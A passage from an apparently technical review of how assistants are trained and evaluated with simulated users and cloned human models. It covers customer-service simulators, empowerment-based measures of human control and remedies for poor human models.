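Customer-service tasks allow simulated customers to be compared directly with people, because a person can play the customer while the agent stays the same. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, Phan and colleagues report a success rate of 63.6% when people played the customer and 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models did. Two small models without special training were more difficult customers than people, and the agent's success rates with them were about 15 and 16 percentage points lower. With simulators built for the purpose, success rates were within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

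Changing the simulator can shift an agent's measured success rate as much as a real improvement in the agent. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

People then attempted 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level was the agent's success rate in five earlier runs with a simulated customer: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The simulated average is therefore 50%, close to the agent's 45.2% with participants in the United States. But at individual levels the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average, and these errors partly cancelled in the overall figures. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks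 at the 60% level.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers picked them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so a few of the "0%" tasks probably had a true success rate above zero. The error also varied by customer, from 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English to 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, differences between the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not significant.

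To measure behaviour as well as success, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* combines six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how often people and simulated customers do certain things. For each such measure, if M is the simulator's value and H is people's, the score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

If 60% of simulated customers but only 30% of people gave their order number straight away, the score would be 67. The other two components compare the agent's success rates and the ratings customers give it afterwards. Three separate groups of people did the same tasks, which shows how closely people match one another. The table compares these groups with the best of the 31 simulators and with UserLM-8B, the *Flipping the Dialogue* simulator trained on real ChatGPT conversations.

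| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1, role-played | UserLM-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| How they share information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

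Simulated customers are generally too polite and cooperative, give all their information at once and rarely object when the agent makes a mistake. Style accounts for about 42% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. An assistant may not need to practise with realistic punctuation, so the index is only a rough guide to which simulator is best for training.

The fine-tuned simulator's low score seems to contradict the results from WildBench and the writing study. A likely reason is that it was trained on recordings of open conversation, but here it had to follow a customer's detailed instructions. Suh and colleagues expect the same difficulty with their simulator, which learned from a one-line aim and the conversation so far. A fine-tuned simulator that is realistic in one setting can therefore be worse than role-play in another, even before the assistant changes.

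The human figures are also imperfect, because the participants in both customer-service studies were told to act as customers. Someone who has actually lost a parcel might be less patient than a volunteer pretending to have lost one, so the gap between real and simulated customers could be wider than the one measured in these studies.

### When real users are easier

Assistants trained with simulated users can do better with real people than with simulated ones. Qian and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on conversations with role-played users, then tested them in two guessing games with five computer science doctoral students as the users. In one game, the model has to work out what the user is thinking of. The smaller model succeeded in 25 of 41 rounds with GPT-4o as the user and in 32 with the students. The larger model succeeded in 23 with GPT-4o and 32 with the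 students. In the other game, the model has to find the hidden twist in a story. The smaller model scored 0.18 with GPT-4o and 0.30 with the students.

The simulated user in the first game could answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". The students were told not to give the answer away, but they sometimes added hints, such as "The event kind of happens in the past, but not that far". The models had seen no such hints from the simulated user in that game but could still use them, so unfamiliar messages aren't always harmful. However, the hints effectively made the game easier. The researchers call the test preliminary, and it doesn't show that practice with simulated users helped, because no untrained model played with the students.

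### Training with less informative users

If simulated users are too helpful, one remedy is to make them less so. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by hiding parts of a cooperative simulated user's messages. A program split each message into sentences and replaced some of them at random with the word "inaudible", leaving the user's goals and knowledge unchanged. The table shows success rates for an agent with 4 billion parameters on retail and booking tasks.

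| User in training | Retail, full messages | Retail, 40% hidden | Booking, full messages | Booking, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full messages | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% hidden | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training the agent with incomplete messages didn't make it better at handling them. Milder masking, a mixture of masking rates and a gradual increase in masking didn't reliably help either. A few of these agents scored about 3 points higher on booking tasks, but scores varied by as much as 6.1 points across three runs of one configuration.

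When the researchers told the agent that messages might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after a gap but its success rate barely changed, so the problem was not simply reluctance to ask. The agent apparently can't tell which gaps matter. The researchers also went back to 150 places in booking conversations where the masking seemed to have removed an important detail. Restoring the user's original words raised success by 11.0 points. Asking the user once to repeat those words recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the cases that held up when the researchers checked them. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

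Bao and colleagues had more success with a different training method. The agent writes down what the task requires, what is still missing and what its last steps achieved. The algorithm then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation, instead of giving every turn in a conversation the same credit. With 40% of sentences hidden, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 76.8% of the booking tasks, compared with 72.0% for ordinary GRPO. Agents trained with the new method on full messages only handled incomplete messages nearly as well as those that had practised with hidden sentences. The 2-billion-parameter agent reached 72.9%. The 4-billion-parameter agent reached 80.8%, compared with 81.5% after practice with hidden sentences, so nearly all of its improvement came from the new method.

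The masking imitates a cooperative customer on a bad phone line, who doesn't know which words were lost but will repeat them if asked. It doesn't imitate people who are vague, mistaken or inconsistent, or who never mention a requirement because they think it is obvious. It also marks every gap, which real customers don't do when they leave something out. The program hides the same share of sentences whatever the agent does, while a real customer may write less after a useless reply and more after a good question.

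## What does the shift do to estimates of a person's control?

Some designers build assistants to increase what a person is able to do, instead of guessing what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. The person wants to go through C, but a robot that tries to infer the goal opens B by mistake. A robot that tries to increase the person's control opens both B and C, and leaves A and D shut because opening them would not add to that control.

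To train such a robot, the designers need a number for how much control a person has. The usual choice is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. If the person takes action b in state s and state s′ follows, then

empowerment(s) = max over p(b) of I(B; S′), where I(B; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | B).

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and p(b) is any probability distribution over the available actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what happens next.

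A drinks machine has four buttons, for tea, coffee, soup and water. If p(b) gives each button the same probability, the four outcomes are equally likely, so H(S′) is 2 bits. The button pressed determines the drink, so H(S′ | B) is 0. The mutual information is therefore 2 bits, and no other p(b) gives more. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes gives log₂ N bits, and actions without any effect give none. If two of the buttons made tea, empowerment would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If instead each button worked only half the time and the machine otherwise served a random drink, empowerment would be 0.45 bits.

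### Where a model of the person enters

The classic definition of empowerment uses only the list of available actions and what each action leads to, without predicting what the person will do. It takes a maximum over action distributions p(b), and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that the maximising distribution is not the one that describes how the agent behaves. A clone's mistakes about the person's behaviour therefore can't affect the classic measure.

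Mistakes about the dynamics can still distort estimates of a person's control. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true dynamics, from subjective empowerment, which uses an agent's beliefs about them. Someone who thinks the soup button is broken has 2 bits of objective empowerment and 1.58 bits of subjective empowerment. An assistant that learned the dynamics from recordings can misestimate empowerment in the same way. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment by training a policy to have as much influence as possible according to a learned model of where actions lead. Such a policy could favour actions whose effects the model exaggerates.

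The person's own behaviour enters through a variant called effective empowerment, which Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. It drops the maximum and uses the person's actual policy, h. For a single step, it is

Σ h(b | s) · P(s′ | s, b) · log₂ [P(s′ | s, b) / P(s′ | s)],

where the sum runs over the person's actions and the next states. The full version looks further ahead and adds up the values over a session. Myers and colleagues chose it partly because observed behaviour shows how a person currently acts, but not how they might act under some more powerful policy. Effective empowerment can never exceed the classic kind, since the person's policy is one of those over which the maximum runs.

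*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the same idea to language models, whose policies researchers can run as often as they like. A person's policy, h, has to come from watching the person or from a learned human model. If designers replace h with a clone, ĥ, the clone's errors carry over into the estimate of control.

### An overrated layout

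Suppose the drinks machine has a touch screen and an assistant arranges the buttons. In the old layout, the person presses tea 70% of the time and each of the other three buttons 10% of the time. The clone has learned this from plenty of recordings. When every button reliably gives a different drink, effective empowerment equals the entropy of the person's choice, here 1.36 bits.

None of the recordings used to train the clone show the new layout. The clone happens to give each button in that layout the same probability, whereas the real person recognises only the tea button and always presses it.

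| Layout | Empowerment | Effective empowerment, from the clone | Effective empowerment, real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 1.36 bits |
| New | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

An assistant that maximises the clone's estimate of control switches to the new layout, which raises the estimate by 0.64 bits but lowers the true value by 1.36 bits. As with reward, the assistant selects a plan because its value is overestimated. It is biased towards unfamiliar layouts whenever the clone's predictions there are too evenly spread. The classic measure is 2 bits for both layouts, so an assistant that maximises it has no reason to switch.

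A clone can also be overconfident. If it predicts that everyone will press the top-left button in the new layout, the estimated control is 0 bits, even if the real person would use all four buttons equally and have 2 bits. The assistant then avoids a layout that would have helped, and the error persists, as it did with the jar that the robot never fetched.

The error can be large even when the clone predicts well. If the clone's probabilities for K buttons differ from the person's by a total variation of δ, a standard inequality limits the difference between the two entropies to

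δ · log₂(K − 1) − δ · log₂ δ − (1 − δ) · log₂(1 − δ),

provided that δ is at most 1 − 1/K. For four buttons and δ = 0.1, this is 0.63 bits. The limit is reached when the person always presses tea and the clone gives tea a probability of 0.9, with the rest split evenly. The clone's cross-entropy is then only 0.11, but it credits someone who never varies with nearly a third of the maximum.

Pooling data from different people causes a similar error without any shift. If half the recorded users always choose tea and the other half always choose coffee, the best clone that can't tell them apart predicts an even split. Its estimate is 1 bit for everyone, although each person's true value is 0.

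All of these cases follow from the definitions. None of the studies of actual assistants described below reports observing such a failure.

### Variety is not the same as control

The person who always presses the tea button may just like tea. They could press any other button, so an effective empowerment of 0 bits doesn't necessarily mean that they lack control. Someone who presses buttons at random, however, has the highest possible effective empowerment.

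Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore measure something else, namely how well a person could reach each of many possible goals. Their measure of power is

log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where V(g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g when they want it, and the sum runs over all the goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that one reliable option counts for more than two unreliable ones. The next table uses ζ = 2 and assumes that the person wants each of the four drinks equally often.

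| How the person uses the buttons | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the same one | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Presses one at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |
| Presses the one for the drink they want | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The same modelling error can now shift the estimate in the opposite direction. If the model predicts random presses and the person always presses one button, the estimate of goal-based power is 2 bits too low, whereas the estimate of effective empowerment is 2 bits too high. With goal-based power, it is easy to make the mistake of assuming that people choose well. A model in which the person always finds the right button gives 2 bits, even if the real person presses tea whatever they want.

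A model cloned from recorded button presses isn't enough to compute V(g), because the recordings don't show what each person wanted. Heitzig and Potham instead assume a policy in which the simulated person sometimes follows habit and otherwise makes Boltzmann-rational choices.

The result depends heavily on β, the reliability of those choices. Suppose a robot offers k buttons, each serving a different goal. Without habits, the simulated person finds the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), and the robot does best by choosing k to be about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, that is about 19 buttons if β is 3 and about 6 if β is 2. If β = 3 fits the person's choices on familiar screens but β = 2 fits them on the new one, the robot offers 19 buttons and predicts a power of 2.40 bits. The person has only 0.69 bits, and would have had 1.09 with six buttons.

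Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of human behaviour, which they call "wishful thinking". They repeat the warning in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), where the calculation takes the human policy as given. As a partial safeguard, the robot in both papers favours actions with high estimated power but doesn't always choose the highest. In the 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(β_r × estimated power), so a higher β_r makes the robot favour high estimates more strongly. Using the clone's estimates of effective empowerment for the two screen layouts, a robot would choose the overrated layout 61% of the time with β_r = 1 and 90% of the time with β_r = 5.

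### What the existing assistants use

Du and colleagues built a copilot for a spacecraft-landing game, and Myers and colleagues built a kitchen helper. Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), and Heitzig and Potham's 2025 robot works in a small gridworld. These systems use human models in quite different ways.

| Assistant | Behaviour used to estimate control | Simulated person in training | Tests with people |
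|---|---|---|---|
| Lander copilot | Random actions | Program imitating a slow pilot | 20 players |
| Kitchen helper | Partner's observed actions | Clone of human cooks | None |
| Coding assistant | Language model's predictions | None; learned from programs written by a language model | 18 programmers |
| Gridworld robot | Assumed mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice | Same assumed policy | None |

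#### The lander copilot

Du and colleagues first tried their approach in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The robot can move the blocks but isn't given the person's goal or policy. To estimate empowerment, it samples 1,000 possible sequences of moves and takes the logarithm of the number of different end states. With the person boxed in at the centre, this robot freed them to reach their goal in every trial, taking 4.8 steps on average. A second robot inferred the goal from two candidates. It took 2.6 steps when the real goal was among them, but succeeded only 55% of the time when it wasn't. Sometimes it put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no more information about the goal.

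For the lander, the researchers replaced empowerment with a faster substitute. From each state, a program tries ten random sequences of actions and measures how much the lander's final positions vary. This estimate uses no learned human policy, so the clone's errors can't affect it. The copilot trained with a simulated person only in its first 500 practice games. This simulated pilot was a program that had learned to land well by reinforcement learning and was then made to repeat its last action 85% of the time. The copilot then continued learning during 50 games with each real player.

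Human players landed successfully in 33% of games with the copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 17% with one trained without it (p < 0.0001). In simulation, the bonus had made little difference to the slow pilot, which landed 37.3% of the time with the bonus and 38.4% without. The simulated pilot the researchers used for practice was therefore a poor guide to how much the bonus would help people.

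The study is weaker evidence that people gained control. On a scale of 1 to 7, players rated their control over the lander's movement at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions (p = 0.175). Some said the copilot made the lander more stable but reduced their control over its sideways movement. If the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Random actions can show that the lander is able to reach many places, but not that the player chooses where it goes.

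#### The kitchen helper

Myers and colleagues' helper learns two estimates of how likely a future state is, one that takes the person's current action into account and one that ignores it. The helper's reward is based on the logarithm of their ratio, which measures how much the action matters. The estimates come from games played with the current helper, so they are on-policy and don't require a separate model of the person. In the experiments, however, the helper's partner was a clone from Laidlaw and Dragan's work, so the helper could exploit the clone's errors. Training with a real person would remove that possibility.

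| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' substitute | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new helper scored highest in all three kitchens, but the other two methods rarely did better than a helper that acted at random. In Coordination Ring, the new helper waited for the clone to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full. Following the partner's lead increases the effect of the partner's actions, even when it delays the soup.

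These scores can't show whether the helper increases a real person's control, because the same clone served as the partner in training and testing. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. They also prove that effective empowerment puts a lower limit on a person's average reward if the person is Boltzmann-rational, possible goals are evenly spread and the horizon is long enough. That limit applies to the policy used to calculate empowerment, so a high value for the clone doesn't guarantee any level of reward for a person who acts differently.

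In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) also rewarded a helper according to how much choice they estimated a simulated partner had. The partner had learned its habits alongside a helper that acted at random and was therefore much less useful than the trained one.

#### The coding assistant

Ellis and colleagues reason that a programmer has little influence while typing something predictable, so an assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when a real choice comes up. For each training example, a program cuts an existing piece of code at a random point. It then takes the longest continuation for which

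−log₂ ĥ(continuation | code so far) < η,

where ĥ is now a language model's prediction and η is a threshold. The assistant learns to suggest that continuation. The left-hand side is a rough estimate of the entropy of what the programmer writes next, and entropy is an upper bound on effective empowerment.

If the code comes from real programmers, the average of −log₂ ĥ is the model's cross-entropy, which can't fall below the true entropy. An inaccurate model therefore makes code look less predictable on average than it is. As a result, the assistant learns to stop sooner and leave more to the person, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

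However, another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the training code rather than people, producing one attempted solution for each of 4,138 programming problems. If language models can predict each other's code more easily than human code, the assistant could learn to write past the point where a real programmer would want to choose. Gemma also simulated the programmer in the main test, in which the assistant raised the success rate by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. The assistant also did better than the alternatives when Llama-3.3-70B simulated the programmer.

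In the user study, 18 programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015, one-sided). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they accepted. The tests with simulated programmers used η = 0.32, which keeps a continuation only if the model gives it a probability of at least 80%. People in a pilot study tended to prefer η = 4, which lowers the minimum to about 6%. A threshold chosen only with simulated programmers might therefore have suited people less well.

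The trained assistant's suggestions were also less frequent and about half as long as the other assistant's, which may explain much of the preference. The study didn't measure how much influence the programmers had over the finished code, so it is stronger evidence for the assistant than for the estimate of empowerment the assistant is based on.

#### The gridworld robot

In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, a locked door stood between the simulated person and the goal square. The robot had no information about which square was the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The simulated person followed the policy assumed in the robot's measure of human power, so the experiment did not test what happens when that policy is wrong. The 2026 paper adds theory but no experiments.

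### Measures without a clone

Using the classic definition of empowerment avoids the clone's errors but can reward kinds of control that are useless to the person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a constructed example with four possible goals and a board of seven switches that affect none of them. One robot policy lets the person flip switches for three steps but blocks every goal. The other freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. Empowerment is 9 bits under the first policy and 3.7 bits under the second, so a robot that maximises empowerment chooses the first, even though it prevents the person from reaching any goal.

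They also derive a measure that designers can calculate from records of real sessions. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, people achieve the goal they are pursuing with probability P, and a session satisfies K goals on average, whether intended or not. Then what happens in a session reveals at least

P · log₂(P / q) + (1 − P) · log₂[(1 − P) / (1 − q)]

bits about the person's goal, where q = K/N is the success rate expected by chance. If people get the drink they want from the four-button machine 90% of the time, P is 0.9, q is 0.25 and the result is 1.37 bits.

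This calculation needs no prediction of what people will do and can use records from sessions with the current assistant, but it requires knowing what each person was trying to achieve. The number must also be read alongside P, because a machine that never serves the requested drink still scores 0.42 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the measure for monitoring but not as a reward, since an assistant trained to raise the number could corrupt the measure.

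## Which remedies have evidence behind them?

An assistant makes mistakes when it relies on a model of human behaviour in situations where the model is poor. Some remedies improve the model in those situations, and others make the assistant rely on it less there. The cooking agents benefited from varied partners and starting positions, which made them less reliant on the model in such situations.

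### Starting from competent behaviour

When a clone reaches a situation that its recordings don't cover, its prediction depends partly on the assumptions it began with. Statisticians call such assumptions a prior. In the simplest case, a prior counts as m imaginary observations, in which the person takes action b with frequency p₀(b). If designers then see n real examples of the situation, k of them with action b, the estimated probability of b is

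(k + m · p₀(b)) / (n + m).

The cook in the jar example opens a jar on the counter nine times out of ten and otherwise ignores it. With no recordings of this situation, a prior that treats both options as equally likely gives 0.5 to opening the jar, which is off by 0.4. A prior based on efficient cooking might give 0.95, which is off by 0.05. After a thousand recordings, the choice of prior hardly matters.

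In a neural network, the weights before training play a role similar to these counts. Ordinary clones start from random weights, so their initial behaviour is close to random. Yang and colleagues instead start from the weights of their self-play agent, which trained in kitchens drawn from about 10¹³ possible layouts. In one version they freeze every layer except the last, so training on the recordings can change which actions the clone takes but not how it represents the kitchen.

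One study trained models to imitate a simulated cook, using its games in 40 kitchens, and tested them in five other kitchens that ranged from easy to hard. Only the models that began with self-play training delivered any soup in the test kitchens, although they predicted the cook's actions no better than the others did.

| Clone | Loss on training data | Loss in the five test kitchens |
|---|---|---|
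| Random start | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| Self-play start | 1.09 | 1.70 |
| Self-play start, most layers frozen | 1.23 | 1.61 |
| Random start, trained on games in the test kitchen | 1.02 | 1.10 |

Recordings from the test kitchen itself lowered the loss by 0.5, although Yang and colleagues suspect that the clones trained on them were partly memorising. A good prior therefore doesn't make up for missing data when the task is to predict single actions.

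When paired with the simulated cook, assistants that had practised with the improved clones earned more than the other assistants in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes only slightly. They tended to stay out of the cook's way, whereas agents trained by self-play often forced the cook to change course. In most of the kitchens, the assistants that had practised with the improved clones also did at least as well as those that had practised in the same kitchen with a clone of the cook's play there.

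The simulated cook was a favourable test case. It waited at random half the time and otherwise followed an efficient plan without errors, so it differed from an optimal player mainly in speed. Preliminary tests with two noisier simulated cooks gave similar results, but no people took part. The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The self-play agent trained for about 600 million steps, compared with 32,000 steps of recorded play. Self-play also requires a simulator and a known reward.

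### Learning a person's habits during the game

Laidlaw and Dragan also begin by assuming competence, but they correct the assumption for each person as the game goes on. Their Boltzmann policy distribution gives each policy π the probability

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the average total reward that the policy earns. After the person has taken actions b₁ to b_t in states s₁ to s_t, the probability becomes

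p(π | actions so far) ∝ p(π) · π(b₁ | s₁) · … · π(b_t | s_t).

Suppose a new cook follows one of three policies for a jar on the counter: always open it (probability 0.7), always ignore it (0.1) or choose at random each time (0.2). The chance that the cook ignores the jar the first time is 0.1 + 0.2/2 = 20%. If the cook ignores it, the first policy is ruled out and the other two are equally likely, so the chance of ignoring it next time is 75%. After the cook has ignored it four times, the chance is 94%. Under ordinary Boltzmann rationality, it would still be 20%.

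A real kitchen allows far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a network that takes the state and 1,000 random numbers as input, so that each set of numbers produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn reward and variety among them. They then train a second network to predict the next action from the game so far, using games played by 50,000 of these policies, so neither network needs human recordings.

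The predictions were tested on the 2019 recordings of real cooks in three kitchens. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play agent predicted no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a clone that had learned from human recordings in the same kitchen. Most of the recorded actions were waiting. Boltzmann rationality did better when those steps were left out, but it still trailed the new model and the clone. All the recordings show two people together, so this test doesn't cover the situations an assistant would create.

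Laidlaw and Dragan also trained assistants with random policies from the distribution as partners. When paired with a human proxy, these assistants did better in all three kitchens than assistants trained with a Boltzmann-rational partner, and nearly as well as one trained with a clone. However, assistants that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't. The researchers suspect that policies with memory are hard to train. Updating during play has therefore improved predictions but hasn't yet produced a more helpful assistant.

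The formula also assumes that a person keeps the same policy. If the cook ignores the jar four times and then starts to open it, both consistent policies are ruled out. Only the random one remains, so the prediction stays at 50% however often the cook opens the jar afterwards. The full model has many more policies, but it would still mix evidence about old and new habits. It is therefore better suited to lasting differences between people than to response shift.

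### When competence is the wrong assumption

Suppose instead that most cooks fail to notice the jar and open it only one time in five. The prior based on efficient cooking is now off by 0.75, while the prior that treats both options equally is off by 0.3. If each prior counts as ten observations, reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 140 recordings with the first prior and about 50 with the second. So a prior that assumes competence can be worse than no prior, and the harm is greatest when there are few recordings.

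Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model may fail with people whose behaviour is far from optimal. People can also look incompetent because they have a different goal, such as making tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup is more efficient. Assuming that people are close to optimal is risky when they need help because of an illness or injury, since a self-play agent may never have moved the way they do.

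### Refining a clone by self-play

Another way to improve a clone is to let it practise after it has learned from people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used this method to build four human proxies for the card game Hanabi. They fitted clones to 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a website whose players follow a shared collection of conventions. Each clone then played with copies of itself while training minimised

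(1 − λ) · (self-play loss) + λ · KL(clone ‖ proxy).

The first term falls as the proxy learns to score points, and the second keeps the proxy close to the original clone, much as piKL does during search. In this direction, the KL term heavily penalises the proxy for rarely making a move that the clone makes often. If the clone makes a certain move 30% of the time and the proxy cuts this to 1%, that move alone adds 0.3 × ln 30, or about 1.02, to the KL term.

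After this practice, far fewer games ended in a score of zero, the penalty for three wrong plays.

| Proxy | Clone's games that scored zero | Proxy's games that scored zero | Proxy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 11.42% | 0.10% | 22.55 |
| Two players, second | 17.70% | 0.04% | 22.97 |
| Three players, first | 75.82% | 0.34% | 20.88 |
| Three players, second | 66.02% | 0.20% | 21.21 |

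In the researchers' published sample of human games, people averaged 23.4 points in two-player games and 23.3 in three-player games. The sample contains no score below 13, so it may leave out the worst games.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether the proxies still played like people. When they paired proxies with the original clones, the teams either did very well or failed completely, which suggests that proxies and clones share conventions but the clones remain fragile. Both two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of moves in human games kept out of training, 3 and 8 percentage points less than their clones. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. In two-player games, people hinted on 47% of the turns when they could, and the proxies on 45% and 48%.

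The prediction test covers only positions that people reached, so it can't show whether a proxy acts like a person after a blunder, which is where practice changed the proxy most. The hint rate is an average, so it could hide the loss of rarer conventions. Fukushima and Puphal's Hanabi results show that a clone can lose people's rarer conventions even when it keeps the most common one. Dizdarević and colleagues leave testing the proxies in games with real people to future work.

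The researchers keep the proxies on their own server and let others submit agents to play with them. Entrants get only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games to learn from, so the challenge tests how well agents can perform with little human data.

| Agent | Human games used | Score with two-player proxies | Score with three-player proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Published sample | 2.12 | 3.31 |
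| Clone refined by self-play | Published sample | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Best response to a clone | Published sample | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |

Refining the clone added more than ten points in both games, but the proxies were made by the same procedure, which could favour agents made that way. Off-belief learning, a method for training agents to cooperate with strangers, beat every agent that learned from the small sample in the two-player game. Using the full collection raised the best-response agent's score by 3 points with two players and 7 with three, so refinement has not removed the need for more recordings.

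### Steering a clone with words

Clones also tend to lose the variety in how people act. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, try to preserve it with a system called MIMIC. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, looks at eight recordings at a time and describes what is distinctive about each. A second network learns to generate such descriptions, in numerical form, from the most recent images. The clone then chooses its action from both the state s and the description m:

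p(b | s) = ∫ p(b | s, m) · p(m | s) dm.

The same state can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on m. A designer can also write the first description to ask for a particular style.

In the cooking game, MIMIC and an ordinary clone with the same kind of network each played the assistant with a human proxy. MIMIC averaged 151.8 points in Cramped Room, against 115.8 for the clone, and 227.6 against 215.8 in Asymmetric Advantages. In a robot task that involves lining up a box, MIMIC succeeded 80% of the time and the clone 66%. The reported robot results are from the settings that performed best, so part of MIMIC's lead there may come from selection.

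Language doesn't explain all the improvement. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random numbers in the box task, the system did worse than MIMIC but still better than the ordinary clone. To test steering, they gave MIMIC descriptions of recordings it hadn't been trained on, and GPT-4o rated how well the resulting behaviour matched. Average ratings ranged from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5, but GPT-4o had also written the descriptions.

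If steering works well, a designer could ask MIMIC to act as a cook who hoards plates and let an assistant practise with it. The cooking scores don't test this use, since MIMIC played the assistant, not the practice partner. MIMIC learned how to act only from the recordings, so it may respond poorly when asked for behaviour unlike anything in them.

### Recording people with the current assistant

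The most direct remedy is to run DAgger's loop with real users, refitting the human model and retraining the assistant after each round of recordings.

New recordings can be far more useful than old ones, especially where the old ones are most misleading. The jar's coverage ratio is 80, so one session with the robot has as many examples of the jar on the counter as 80 sessions without it. A 100-step session with the robot would contain about 80 such examples. If they were independent, they would be enough to estimate a probability of 0.9 to within about 0.03. But they all come from one cook, and learning how cooks differ requires recording more cooks.

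On-policy recordings also capture response shift, but each batch shows how people reacted to the last version of the assistant, and they may react differently to the next one.

The loop is slow and puts the greatest risk on the first users, because the assistant's model of them is worst at the start. A wrong prediction might slow a cook down, but a car that wrongly predicts that other drivers will make room could cause a crash. Training a chat assistant takes so many replies that real users can't replace a simulator, though they can help update it between runs.

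In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) tested repeated retraining with ten participants, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm that shared control with them. Each participant reached for a cup nine times and opened a drawer nine times. The robot had no earlier experience of either task, and the researchers retrained it on that person's own recordings after every third attempt.

At first, people had to guide the arm all the way. After six attempts at the drawer, they used the joystick for a significantly smaller share of the time than they did without assistance (t(29) = 10.5, p < 0.001). The test treats 30 attempts by ten people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The robot also kept its ability to help with earlier goals. When people returned to two goals it could assist with from the start, a version trained on all the tasks helped about as much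 as one trained on a single task.

The study shows that repeated retraining with real people is practical, at least when a few recordings are enough and each person has their own model. It doesn't show that on-policy data caused the improvement, because no group used a robot trained on the same number of unassisted attempts. The results for Du and colleagues' lander copilot, which also kept learning from each player, don't show this either.

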